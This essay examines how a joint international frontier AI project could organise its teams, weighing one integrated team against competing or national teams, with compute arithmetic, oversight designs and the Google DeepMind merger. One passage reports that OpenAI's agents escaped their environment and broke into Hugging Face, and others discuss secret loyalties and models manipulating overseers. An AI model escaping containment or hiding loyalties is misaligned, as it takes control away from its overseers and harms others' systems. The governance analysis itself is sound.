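# How to organise the teams inside a joint international frontier AI project

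## What a joint AI project is, and why its internal structure matters

In a joint AI project, several countries would together fund and govern a single effort to develop the most advanced AI models. This would replace or absorb the separate efforts that those countries and their companies now run. No such project exists as of 4 December 2026. The closest is a European research laboratory that seven governments announced on 2 December, but its founders want it to work alongside Europe's existing AI companies.

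People who propose joint projects mostly discuss which countries should belong, how those countries should vote and who should share the benefits. They spend less time on whether the project's thousands of researchers, many of them from companies that used to be rivals, should work as one team, as several competing teams or as separate national teams.

### How developers build a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Building one takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. Compute comes from data centres full of specialised chips called GPUs, and developers often measure it in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour.

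Much of that compute goes into experiments. Researchers train many small models to find out which designs, data and training methods are worth trying at full size, and these experiments together can use more compute than training the final model. Whoever allocates the compute therefore largely decides whose ideas get tested.

The next step is the large training run, in which thousands of chips work for weeks or months to train one model to predict vast amounts of text and other data. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, and copying the weights costs almost nothing compared with producing them, so both a thief and a partner about to leave the project would want them.

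Developers then train the model further on narrower material, so that it follows instructions, solves harder problems and refuses dangerous requests. This later training can add a lot of ability, so when a large run ends, nobody fully knows what it has produced. Staff and sometimes outside evaluators test the model for dangerous skills and behaviour its developers did not intend. Finally, the company releases the model, often to selected customers first.

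A gate is a decision point that a model or a team must pass before a larger training run or a release. Someone must have the authority to refuse. Release gates alone are not enough, because a model can do harm while still inside the company. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

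### Why competing developers race

Racing means doing less safety work or testing in order to reach a capability before a rival does. A developer that moves faster because it found a more efficient way to run the same tests is not racing.

Suppose two companies each have a model that needs three more months of testing. If one waits, it may lose customers, investors and staff to the one that releases first. If an under-tested model causes harm, much of the harm falls on people outside the company. Each company therefore has a reason to cut testing short whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that they each test for the full three months.

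Some people inside the leading companies describe their position in roughly these terms. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to do reliably what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Axios, which collected these statements, gives no figure for how much testing either company dropped because of the other, so the statements are better evidence of the pressure than of its effects. Governments feel the pressure too. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

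Competition can also push towards safety. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, made this point in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. Forethought noted that rivals have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products where customers want them and can tell the difference. The last condition is hard to meet, because customers soon notice a chatbot that makes things up but have little chance of noticing one that would help somebody attack a power grid.

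### Proposals for a single project

A joint project is attractive because it puts the rivals into one organisation, so they no longer have to beat each other. Many proposals are called "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded in the 1950s. Some would give European scientists shared computers, and others would create an international institute to test models that other people have built. Only a third kind, in which governments build frontier models together, would be a joint project.

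Within that third group, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, has proposed pooling many countries' and companies' resources in one civilian effort, and the philosopher William MacAskill has sketched a US-led project modelled on Intelsat, the international body that set up the first global communications satellite network. Another piece in the series that includes MacAskill's sketch, Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), proposes that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous abilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and encourage helpful ones such as forecasting. This narrower restriction is meant to give countries less reason to race and companies less reason to resist.

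Forethought's 2024 note concerned a Western project closely tied to the US government, not one governed by several countries, but two of its suggestions are also relevant here. A central project could do only the large training runs and safety testing, and share models slightly behind its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Alternatively, governments could let several projects continue separately and require each to get a central body's approval before it trains a much more capable model.

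Forethought stressed that it was very unsure, but its best guess was that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power. It also judged that the choice between one project and several matters less than whether the chosen arrangement is designed well or badly. If that is right, the design of a joint project deserves at least as much attention as the decision to merge.

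### How a race could continue indoors

Forethought's note also raises a problem for the whole idea, but only in one sentence: "There could still be some racing between teams within a single project."

Suppose a joint project has two teams, each building its own model, and enough compute for one very large run next year. The project's leaders will give that run to the team with the better results in June. Neither team has customers to lose, but either could lose its compute, its best staff and perhaps its existence. A team that spends May on extra safety tests has less time to improve its results before the decision. Merging two companies into one project can therefore leave them with the same reason to cut back on testing that they had as competitors.

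Merging everyone into one team removes that contest, but Forethought pointed out that a single project leaves fewer outsiders with the technical expertise and incentive to expose malpractice. One of its worries was secret loyalties, meaning that somebody covertly trains a model to serve a particular person or group. Rival companies might catch this, but inside one integrated organisation, the people best able to catch it could be colleagues of the people who did it. So the designer of a joint project wants to remove the pressure to cut corners but keep the habit of checking one another's work, and both come from having separate teams.

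A joint project that leaves out a major AI power still has a rival, however its teams are organised. Forethought suggested that centralising Western development might lead China to speed up its own. In that case, outside pressure could reach every team.

### Three structures and four decisions

An integrated team is one development organisation that builds one main line of models under one leadership. It can have hundreds of groups that do different parts of the same job, such as preparing data or running safety tests. Competing teams are teams in the same project that pursue the same goal separately. National teams are teams that individual member countries staff, host and largely pay for. They may compete or divide the work between them.

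Four decisions separate these structures in practice. The table gives the arrangement that each structure would most naturally produce.

| Decision | Integrated team | Competing teams | National teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who allocates compute | One leadership, across groups that work on the same models | A central office, which divides it between rivals and can cut one off | Each country for its own machines, or a council that divides a common pool |
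| Who holds the weights | One security organisation | Each team, unless the centre keeps every copy | Each country, probably on its own soil |
| Who approves the next training run | The leadership, or a board above it | The centre, which can compare the teams first | A vote of the members, or each country for its own team |
| Who hires and promotes | One personnel system | Team leaders, while the centre decides what happens to the losers' staff | National employers, to whom staff expect to return |

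A project can mix the columns. It could let national teams hire their own people while a central body holds all the weights, or let two teams compete on research ideas and then combine them for the large training run. A project's label is therefore only a rough guide to how it works. Teams in two projects that are both described as competitive could face quite different pressures if one project gives the winner all the compute and the other guarantees each team a share.

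The decisions also affect one another. A gate has little force over a team that holds its own weights and chips, because the team could continue anyway. Forethought observed that some openings for attackers increase with the number of projects, since each needs its own security system. By the same reasoning, teams within one project that keep separate copies of their weights could give attackers more openings.

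### Where things stand on 4 December 2026

No joint project exists, and no government has announced a plan to merge its frontier development with another's. Between September and early December, governments did agree on a US-China dialogue with a channel for reporting incidents, a US-China understanding on military AI, and one shared European laboratory.

The United States and China have so far only talked. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) reports that in September the two governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and Beijing calls it the "AI Dialogue". Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices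 for testing advanced models before release, but he did not mention building anything together (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader deal on safety management, but BigGo is a news aggregator and its short report does not specify the guardrails. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. This is a move away from the pooling of compute that a joint project would require.

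The two presidents also took different positions in their speeches. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", while Xi had argued in July that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported. Xi's concrete offers are open-source models and shared cloud services for developing countries, neither of which would merge anyone's frontier work.

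Two other efforts from September are easy to confuse with a joint project. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Such a body would inspect other people's models rather than build its own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have worked together on safety, but they remain competitors, and Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive wanted the US government to "mediate or at least enable" such cooperation. In October, the Chinese outlet 新智元, in *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026), attributed to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the idea that the three companies might end up as one. Even if the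 report is accurate, this is speculation about companies and involves no government.

Europe has come closest to a joint frontier AI project. On 2 December Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, with the European Commission's support, launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory. Private partners, including the chip maker AMD, have pledged €800 million over five years, according to the French presidency's press release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). The governments also plan to supply 100 million GPU-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously, while the largest AI companies run hundreds of thousands.

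The trade publication Telecompaper describes EFAI as a laboratory for frontier models (*EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*). EFAI's founders instead emphasise open science and research "beyond large language models" that is too long-term for venture capital. They also say that Europe must keep supporting its existing companies. EFAI is jointly funded and owned, but it does not absorb anyone's separate effort, so it does not meet the definition of a joint project.

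EFAI is still the best current example of governments having to answer the four questions in the table. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, a consortium of the member states will own the laboratory, which will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the compute among them. That resembles an integrated team. The founders have not settled the licences for the models and their weights, or said how many GPU-hours each country will supply and from which sites. Libnanews reports no rule on who would approve a large training run. The laboratory should begin operating in the second quarter of 2027 but does not yet have a director.

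Published work offers little help with these choices to EFAI's founders or to anyone planning a more ambitious project. Forethought's seven-piece series on an international project covers topics such as voting rules, the founding of the United Nations and what a project would owe to countries outside it, but none of the seven summaries mentions dividing the project into teams. The 2024 note does discuss checks and balances, but these mostly govern how the project deals with outsiders, for example by limiting its lobbying or letting other firms sell access to its models. Direct evidence on teams has to come from organisations that have already faced the choice, chiefly weapons laboratories, large physics collaborations and the AI companies themselves.

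## The case for one integrated team

The first argument for an integrated team is that security and safety experts are scarce. The engineers who can stop a government from stealing a model's weights, and the researchers who can tell whether a model behaves as its developers intend, are scattered across rival companies and countries. Brundage pointed out in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the best cybersecurity engineer and the best safety engineer each help only one project today, which may not be the one with the most capable models. If a joint project has three teams that each build a model, each team needs its own security staff and testers, so the project still has too few of them. An integrated team can have them all work on one system.

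It can also put all its compute behind that system. Competing teams would each spend part of their share rediscovering what the others already know, and none could carry out as large a training run as the whole project could. How much this matters depends on how developers use their compute, as a worked example below shows.

An integrated team also has no rival inside the project. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argued that a hypothetical project run by the US government could set one standard for when to pause, with no fear that the developer with the weakest safeguards would pull ahead. She took no view on whether the government should create such a project. Companies do have that fear, and Anthropic's safety policy at the time let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious rival was outpacing it. Groups inside an integrated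 team would still compete for staff and promotions, but no group would lose its model because another group's model was ready sooner.

Finally, a single leadership can stop all of the project's work. A company can already halt its own work, as OpenAI did with parts of its development in 2026, but its rivals can carry on. Brundage wants the merged project to be far enough ahead of everyone else to take its time on safety, though he accepts that developers outside it would limit how long it could wait. Forethought agrees that a larger lead gives a project less reason to race, but adds that if a government merges its developers to beat China, its leaders may find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment. An integrated team makes stopping easier to carry out, but does not guarantee that leaders will be willing to stop.

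### Brundage's staged plan

Brundage proposes that a small but growing coalition of companies and countries work through four overlapping steps. They would first design and build secure chips and data centres. Next, they would pool their safety research and agree on how to make AI more capable without losing control of it. Only in the third step would they combine their compute, engineers and secret techniques to build AI well beyond human level. Finally, they would distribute weaker or smaller versions around the world. Brundage chose this order because he expects that somebody would probably steal the results if companies pooled their best techniques first.

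Companies could stay largely separate for the first two steps. They might build a data centre together, sharing its power supply and guards while each kept its own chips. They could also commit compute gradually. One company might contribute 1% of its chips, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%, so that no company takes a large risk at any one time.

The safety step includes mutual red teaming, in which companies deliberately attack each other's systems to find faults. AI companies do this to their own systems and hire outsiders to help, but they rarely give competitors more access than any customer gets. Brundage wants them to, because some of the best people to find faults in one company's model work for another. The companies would also combine their separate safety policies into one, and ask governments and the public how much risk is acceptable. His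 example is whether to accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe to reach the next level of capability.

Brundage expects this checking to create "soft pressure to consolidate", because some teams and designs will do better under it than others. The coalition would then put its combined talent behind "a specific system or small number of systems", since it would not have the resources to scale up everything. It would use the safety methods developed earlier to help choose those systems, and would test them repeatedly as it scaled them up.

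This is a better way to choose a winner than comparing the models' abilities alone. Extra safety tests would improve a team's chances of selection instead of harming them, provided the people choosing actually put safety first. But mutual red teaming depends on testers who did not build the model they are attacking. Once the teams consolidate around one system, no such testers remain unless the project sets up a separate group. If the project scales up two or three systems, the builders of each can still attack the others. The size of Brundage's "small number" could therefore greatly affect how much checking continues, but he does not say how he would choose between one system and several.

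He is also unsure how much the project's own staff should know. If everyone knows every technique for training models more efficiently, one person who leaves or leaks could help an outside project catch up. He therefore suggests limiting the damage from any one leak by dividing up the secrets, so that a person who knows how the project prepares its data might not know how it runs its models efficiently. He recommends trying this on a small scale first, because it would strain the project's culture and might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. If dividing the secrets proved unworkable, the project would have to rely on having far more compute than anyone else.

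Segmentation also weakens the main argument for an integrated team. The project brings scarce experts together to work on one system, but segmentation stops some of them from seeing parts of it. An expert who cannot see how a model was trained is less likely to notice that someone trained it badly, or trained it to serve a particular person. Brundage's other safeguards would help a little. He wants everyone to know exactly who can change a model's goals, and he wants staff to be able to expose their leaders' false statements quickly. But staff can only do that if they know enough to recognise a statement as false.

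### Hastings-Woodhouse's organisation chart

Brundage says little about who would report to whom. Hastings-Woodhouse drew up an organisation chart after interviewing experts in AI safety and governance. Her chart is for a national project, so a joint one would have to replace the US President and Congress with something that several governments accept.

The central body is a civilian board of technical experts with the legal power to refuse permission for the project's next step. Before a large training run starts, the technical team must give the board a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. It must do so again when the run ends, before staff use the model internally, and whenever they want to give the model more data, compute or access to other systems. The board can let the project continue only by a supermajority vote. In a joint project, a treaty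 would probably take the place of an act of Congress.

Two smaller bodies would keep the board from relying entirely on the people who build the models. An internal audit team would check whether staff follow the safety rules and look for ways the project's safety techniques could fail. A separate risk-monitoring team would estimate, at each gate, the probability of each serious outcome if the project went ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse separates estimating risk from managing it because people who must decide whether a risk is worth taking may bias their estimate of its size. A 1983 report by the US National Research Council recommended keeping the two conceptually distinct but not putting them in separate teams, in case the staff stopped talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes justify separate teams and suggests that they meet weekly.

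Technical staff would report dangerous model abilities to the auditors and risk monitors as well as the project's leaders, which would make it harder for the leaders to hide a bad result. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run by asking a designated colleague to stop it. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the halt might have to justify it to the auditors and risk monitors within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. A saboteur could abuse this power, but the need for approval is meant to limit the damage.

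The chart also allows some duplication. Nobody knows which approach to AI safety will work, if any, so Hastings-Woodhouse would give each research agenda its own sub-team. The sub-teams would meet regularly and could merge if one direction looked especially promising. This lets an integrated project explore several ideas without building several frontier models. Safety sub-teams also probably have less reason to cut corners than teams whose models compete for release. But they would all study models from the same main line, so if the project's basic training method had a hidden flaw, each sub-team might mistake it for a normal feature of AI.

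Much of this design comes from other dangerous work. Nuclear regulators let staff formally challenge safety decisions, and Toyota lets production workers stop the line. These examples show that junior staff can have such powers without bringing an organisation to a standstill, but not that an AI project can write a convincing safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write one for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

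### What splitting the compute costs

Suppose a joint project has 100 units of compute for the year. It can give them all to one team, or give 33 to each of three teams. Whether the three teams' models would be much weaker than the single team's depends on how much of the compute goes into the final training run.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates this share for three companies. Final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The figures were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models. For simplicity, the table groups all of this under "experiments" and uses a final run of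 10 units, close to OpenAI's share.

| Arrangement | Final run | Experiments per team | Experiments in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Three teams that keep the same proportions | 3 each | 30 | 90 |
| Three teams that each insist on a 10-unit run | 10 each | 23 | 69 |
| Three teams that experiment separately, then share one run | 10 | 30 | 90 |

If the teams keep the same proportions, each final run shrinks from 10 units to 3. Research on how models improve with scale generally finds that a language model's prediction error is proportional to C^−a, where C is the training compute and a is well below 1. If a were 0.05, for example, the smaller run's error would be about 6% higher. It is hard to say what 6% means in practice, but past models offer a rough comparison. According to Epoch AI, the research organisation where Denain and Wu published their estimates, OpenAI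 has historically increased training compute about 100 times with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, although GPT-5 was an exception. On that scale, a cut from 10 units to 3 is equivalent to losing about a quarter of a generation (log 3.3 ÷ log 100 ≈ 0.26).

Under developers' safety rules, a threefold difference would have led OpenAI to repeat its tests for dangerous abilities, but not Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Hastings-Woodhouse noted in 2025 that OpenAI's framework required new tests each time effective compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms, doubled. Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind for a sixfold one. A threefold difference could still matter a great deal to a joint project that had a close rival outside.

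Each of the three teams could match the single team's final run by spending 10 of its 33 units on it, but that would leave 23 for experiments, compared with 90 for the single team. Each team would know much less about what to put into its run, and the project would do the same large run three times. Splitting the compute looks much worse with MiniMax's higher share. A single team would spend 23 units on the final run and 77 on experiments, while a team that matched the run from its 33 units would have only 10 left for everything else. If the final run needed more than a third of the project's compute, none of the three teams could match it.

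Splitting the project loses the least when the teams separate only for the experiments and then share one final run. Each of the three teams has 30 units to try its own ideas, and the project still trains a 10-unit model. The remaining loss comes from repeated work. If each team spends 10 of its 30 units learning the same things, the project uses 30 units to gain 10 units' worth of knowledge, so its 90 units of experiments produce only as much as 70 would without the repetition. More generally, if each team repeats s units of the same work, the project loses 2s. Teams that share results can keep s small, although some repetition is useful because a second team may find that the first team's result was wrong.

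Combining separate models can also produce a better one. Oriol Vinyals, who helped lead the development of Google's Gemini models, described an early example in *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, a conversation published by The Transcript Desk. He and his colleagues trained 50 image-recognition models, each specialising in a category such as cars or wild animals. They then used distillation, which means training one model to reproduce what other models have learned. The result was much more accurate than any single model they could have trained directly on the same images. However, one team planned those 50 models to fit together, and three rival teams might build models that are much harder to combine.

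Denain and Wu's estimates come from only three companies and have wide margins of error. Without its video models, for example, MiniMax's share could be from 6.4% to 23.5%. The estimates also measure spending rather than calculations performed. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably take a larger share of the computing than of the money. That means the disadvantage of splitting is somewhat larger than the example suggests. Even so, the compute argument mainly supports sharing the final run, and gives less reason to have only one team deciding what to try beforehand.

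### The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

Google had two large AI research groups for nine years before it merged them. Jeff Dean co-founded Google Brain in the United States in 2011. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and kept running it from London after Google bought it in 2014. By the early 2020s, both groups were trying to build very general models. In April 2023, after ChatGPT had taken Google by surprise, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, combined them as Google DeepMind under Hassabis. He said that one focused team with Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Alba and Love, 2023).

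The researchers gave similar reasons. Dean had written a half-page memo saying that it was silly to fragment Google's efforts. He recalled in 2026 that the company had been splitting its best ideas and its compute between groups that were not really working together. Noam Shazeer, another of Gemini's leaders, said that one unified team was much better than five small ones. Koray Kavukcuoglu, then the unit's chief technology officer, said that team organisation had mattered less when AI research was more academic, but that building a large model had become a major operation that needed many people working on the same thing.

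For a while the results seemed to support them. A year after the merger, Pichai wrote in Google's *Building for our AI future* that the merger had helped speed up development of the Gemini models. The industry widely saw Gemini 3, released in November 2025, as closing the gap with Google's rivals, according to NDTV's *Google Names Nobel Laurate Demis Hassabis To New AI Role* (2026).

The following summer was much worse. Gemini 3.5 Pro, the next flagship model, missed its planned June launch and was still unreleased in August (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Shazeer left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for his work at DeepMind, left for Anthropic. On 5 August, Google announced that Hassabis would give up day-to-day management and that Dean was leaving to start a company with Vinyals and two other senior colleagues. Google said the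 two moves were unconnected (Axios, 2026, *Google's AI leadership shuffle*). Axios also reported that several employees had resigned over a deal with the Pentagon, which had nothing to do with how Google organised its teams.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, blamed departures and "poor compute allocation", and said DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory. This is one firm's opinion, and Pichai maintained that Google had the talent and compute to compete. If SemiAnalysis is right about compute, though, the merger failed to solve one of the problems it was meant to solve. Putting all the chips under one leadership ends the split between groups, but the leaders can still make bad decisions about which experiments to run.

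The 2023 merger does not settle whether one team is better, because Google was also spending more on AI and responding to a new competitor, and either could explain why Gemini improved. The case does show that an integrated team can catch up with strong rivals and then lose its position within a year. It also shows how exposed such a team is to losing a few people. Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer led Gemini together until the summer, and by August all three had left. Google had no second team with its own leaders and model to fall back on.

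Merging would be harder for a joint project than it was for Google, which owned both groups and could order them to combine. Even so, Dean described the eight-hour time difference between London and California as a serious complication. Kavukcuoglu, who took over the merged unit in August, had moved from London to California during the previous year, and Hindustan Times' *Inside Google's AI reset* described the reorganisation as a shift back towards California. Countries that join an integrated project might worry that work that starts out in several capitals may gradually move to where the leaders are based.

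### Objections to having one team

When one leadership chooses which ideas get compute, its mistaken view can shape all of the project's work. If the leaders believe that a training method removes dangerous behaviour when it only hides it, no other team will have tried a different method whose results would reveal the mistake. Forethought also expected that fewer projects could reduce innovation.

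Brundage argues for merging by observing that AI companies often seem surprised by what their competitors publish. This suggests that each has discovered things the others have not, so combining their knowledge should produce a better model. But they probably made different discoveries because they were working separately, and a merged team can combine those discoveries only once. Kavukcuoglu joked that Google "mapped and then we reduced", referring to a programming method that splits a job among many machines and then combines their answers. Google's merged team inherited years of separate work. A joint project that began with one team would have less to combine.

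Defenders of a single team can reply that its members don't all have to agree. Since most compute goes into experiments, leaders could set some aside for ideas they think are wrong, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for safety research. This answers the worry about innovation well, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about hidden flaws, because people who share the same training data, tools and managers may overlook the same problems.

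Bureaucracy is a simpler objection, and Brundage largely concedes it. Asked whether his project would become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy, he answers, "It could be!" He suggests that the project should avoid voting rules that reduce every decision to whatever the most reluctant member will accept, and should leave jobs such as chip design to companies that do them better. He also wants its founders to plan how to wind it down if it fails. This is sensible advice, but an integrated team makes failure harder to recognise. It can always blame slow progress on the difficulty of the problem, because there are no other teams working in the same year under the same rules to compare it with.

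The most serious objection is that one team would concentrate too much power. Forethought worries that a single project would control far more resources than any company does now and would have no competitor forcing it to sell its best models. It would also work more closely with its government, since there is only one president. In the worst case, a small group could use the project's AI to take control of a country and keep it. Forethought accepts that good rules could reduce these risks, but points out that rules are easier to reverse than competition, and doubts that anything would force such a powerful project to keep obeying them.

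Brundage replies that where the AI is built and who controls it are separate questions. For example, European governments share control of one set of physics instruments at CERN, and governments make electricity monopolies serve everyone. He would let governments and the public help decide how the AI behaves, require more people to approve a decision the more dangerous it is, and have randomly chosen citizens make some decisions so that no company or country could steer the outcome. He admits that such arrangements do not always work, but thinks the danger of cutting corners on safety and security makes them worth trying.

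Shared control would probably protect a joint project better than the mainly American one that Forethought had in mind, because several governments would have to agree to change a treaty, while one government can change its own rules. The protection is weaker if one country hosts the data centres and holds the weights. This is a practical concern because Brundage would like the United States to lead the project from the beginning.

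Votes and treaties also control only the decisions that somebody brings to them, so they would not catch a secret loyalty trained into a model. Finding one takes people who have access to the model, understand how its developers trained it and can report what they find without ruining themselves. Hastings-Woodhouse intends her auditors to do this, although her report does not cover the wider risks of concentrated power. She acknowledges that few people understand both AI and auditing, and that the project may have drafted most of the AI companies' staff. She would therefore look to government testers and to independent organisations such as METR, which evaluates frontier models.

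The best argument for an integrated team is that it gathers the scarce experts around one system, but this also leaves few experts outside the team to examine that system. Dividing the project into competing teams would not fully solve this, because the same leaders would employ everyone. It would at least give the project some people who can examine a frontier model they did not build.

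## The case for several competing teams

The main reason to have several teams is that nobody knows which way of building a powerful, controllable model will work. Several teams can try different ways at once, whereas an integrated team has to settle on one main way. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, describes trustworthy AI as an unsolved scientific problem, so any ambitious approach to it may fail. The report argues that today's companies do little to spread that risk because most of them copy each other's strategies, which leaves their approaches "strongly correlated along the path of least resistance". If so, a joint project that turned each company into a team might end up with several versions of one approach unless somebody made sure that the teams differed.

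Rivals also look for each other's faults, as Forethought noted, but today's companies see too little of each other's systems to do it well. A joint project could arrange the mutual red teaming that Brundage proposes and give each team the others' training records. But a team gains nothing by reporting a fault that its own model shares, and if all the teams want larger training runs, none of them has much reason to tell the project's leaders that larger runs are dangerous.

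The remaining argument is that no single group has all the expertise. Brundage used this as a reason to merge, but a merged team usually has to choose one way of preparing data and one set of training software, and the people who know the other ways stop practising them. Separate teams keep those skills in use, which matters if the project's first choice turns out to be wrong.

### Three chances instead of one

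If three approaches each have a 30% chance of working and succeed or fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The chance that at least one works is therefore about 66%. If the three always succeed or fail together, that chance is only 30%.

Real teams would fall somewhere in between. They would read the same papers, train on much of the same text and hire from the same few companies. In a simple model, a shared cause decides all three results with probability c, and the results are independent otherwise. The chance of at least one success is then 0.30c + 0.66(1 − c).

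| How often a shared cause decides all three results | Chance that at least one approach works |
|---|---|
| Never | 66% |
| A quarter of the time | 57% |
| Half of the time | 48% |
| Three quarters of the time | 39% |
| Always | 30% |

Each extra team raises the chance of success by less than the one before. If the teams' approaches are independent, a second team adds 21 percentage points, a third adds 15 and a fourth adds 10. Making the existing teams more different can help more than adding another. If a shared cause decides the results half of the time, adding a fourth team raises the chance of success by about 5 points, while keeping three teams and reducing the shared cause's influence to a quarter of the time raises it by about 9.

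Splitting the compute also makes each team weaker, so if a single team would have a 30% chance of success, each of three smaller teams would have less. If their approaches are independent, each needs only about an 11% chance for the project to have a 30% chance that at least one succeeds. If a shared cause makes all three succeed or fail together half of the time, each needs about 17%. Splitting can therefore greatly reduce each team's chance and still improve the project's overall chance, provided the teams' approaches really differ.

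This argument assumes the project can tell when an approach has worked. It often can with methods for making models more capable, but a safety method can fail without anybody noticing. Suppose the project's tests pass every sound method and a fifth of the faulty ones. A single team with a 30% chance of producing a sound method then has a 14% chance of producing a faulty one that passes. With three such teams working independently, and leaders who choose at random among the methods that pass, the project has a 56% chance of adopting a sound method and a 26% chance of adopting a faulty one, both nearly double the chances with one team.

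If the rival teams also search each other's methods for faults and catch half of those that the tests miss, the project has a 61% chance of adopting a sound method and a 14% chance of adopting a faulty one. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the arguments about variety and fault-finding depend on each other. Without mutual checking, having several teams raises the chance of mistakenly adopting an unsafe method as well as the chance of finding a safe one.

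### What the teams would compete on

Competing teams could each build a complete model, each adapt the same base model, or compete only on safety methods. The choice determines how much the competition costs and which mistakes all the teams are likely to share.

| What the teams compete on | What the project pays for more than once | Where all the teams could share a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | Experiments, final training runs and security | Habits and data common to the whole field |
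| Safety methods only | Safety research | The one model that every team studies |
| Work built on a shared base model | Later training and product testing | The base model, and the tests of it |

Teams that build whole models can differ the most, because they can choose their own data, designs and training methods. They are also the most expensive, as the compute example in the previous section showed.

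Competing only on safety methods is much cheaper, because the project trains one main line of models and gives each team a copy of the weights. Every team starts with the same model, so the leaders can compare the methods fairly. This arrangement goes a little further than the safety sub-teams in Hastings-Woodhouse's organisation chart, which explore different ideas but don't compete for adoption. It has the same weakness, since every team would study the same line of models.

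A shared base model comes between the two. Forethought suggested a central project that would do only the large training runs and safety testing, and comments on its 2024 note include a similar proposal for a "Pre-Training Project". Only this organisation would be allowed to increase the compute used in pre-training (the large training run). It would also do some later training, including training that turns the model into an AI researcher, to assess whether the model could contribute to a global catastrophe. The rules would forbid it from doing anything else. More than five companies would adapt the model, build products, sell access and check the safety of particular uses.

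This arrangement mainly aims to limit the central project's power. The project could not sell its own AI services at monopoly prices or use the profits for lobbying, and companies would compete to serve customers. It would also end the contest among members to build the biggest model. The proposal acknowledges that it is still unclear whether rules could hold such a powerful organisation to so narrow a job.

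It also puts the competition where it does less for safety. Customers and competitors would expose a poor product fairly quickly, but a single organisation would judge the catastrophic risks, and no rival would have trained a comparable model. A joint project could address this by having two teams assess the base model separately before anybody adapts it. That would cost far less than training two base models, but neither team would learn whether a different base model would have had the same fault.

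### The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint

Juijn and colleagues wanted European governments to fund between three and ten work programmes, each following a neglected approach to trustworthy AI. One might design systems that engineers can mathematically prove will stay within set limits. Another might study the patterns inside trained models to find out how those models reach their answers. The leaders would divide the compute among the programmes. Running them one after another would need less compute at any one time, but Juijn and colleagues thought this would be too slow for Europe to catch up.

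They estimated that the whole institution would cost €30–35 billion over three years, mostly for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, each with two AI chips, and the buildings and equipment around them. They wanted the superchips in no more than five places, because chips in a large training run have to exchange data very quickly. By their 2024 calculation, a campus with 40,000 superchips could train a model as large as those the leading companies then had in development. Five campuses could therefore train about five full-size models at once, so ten programmes would have to take turns.

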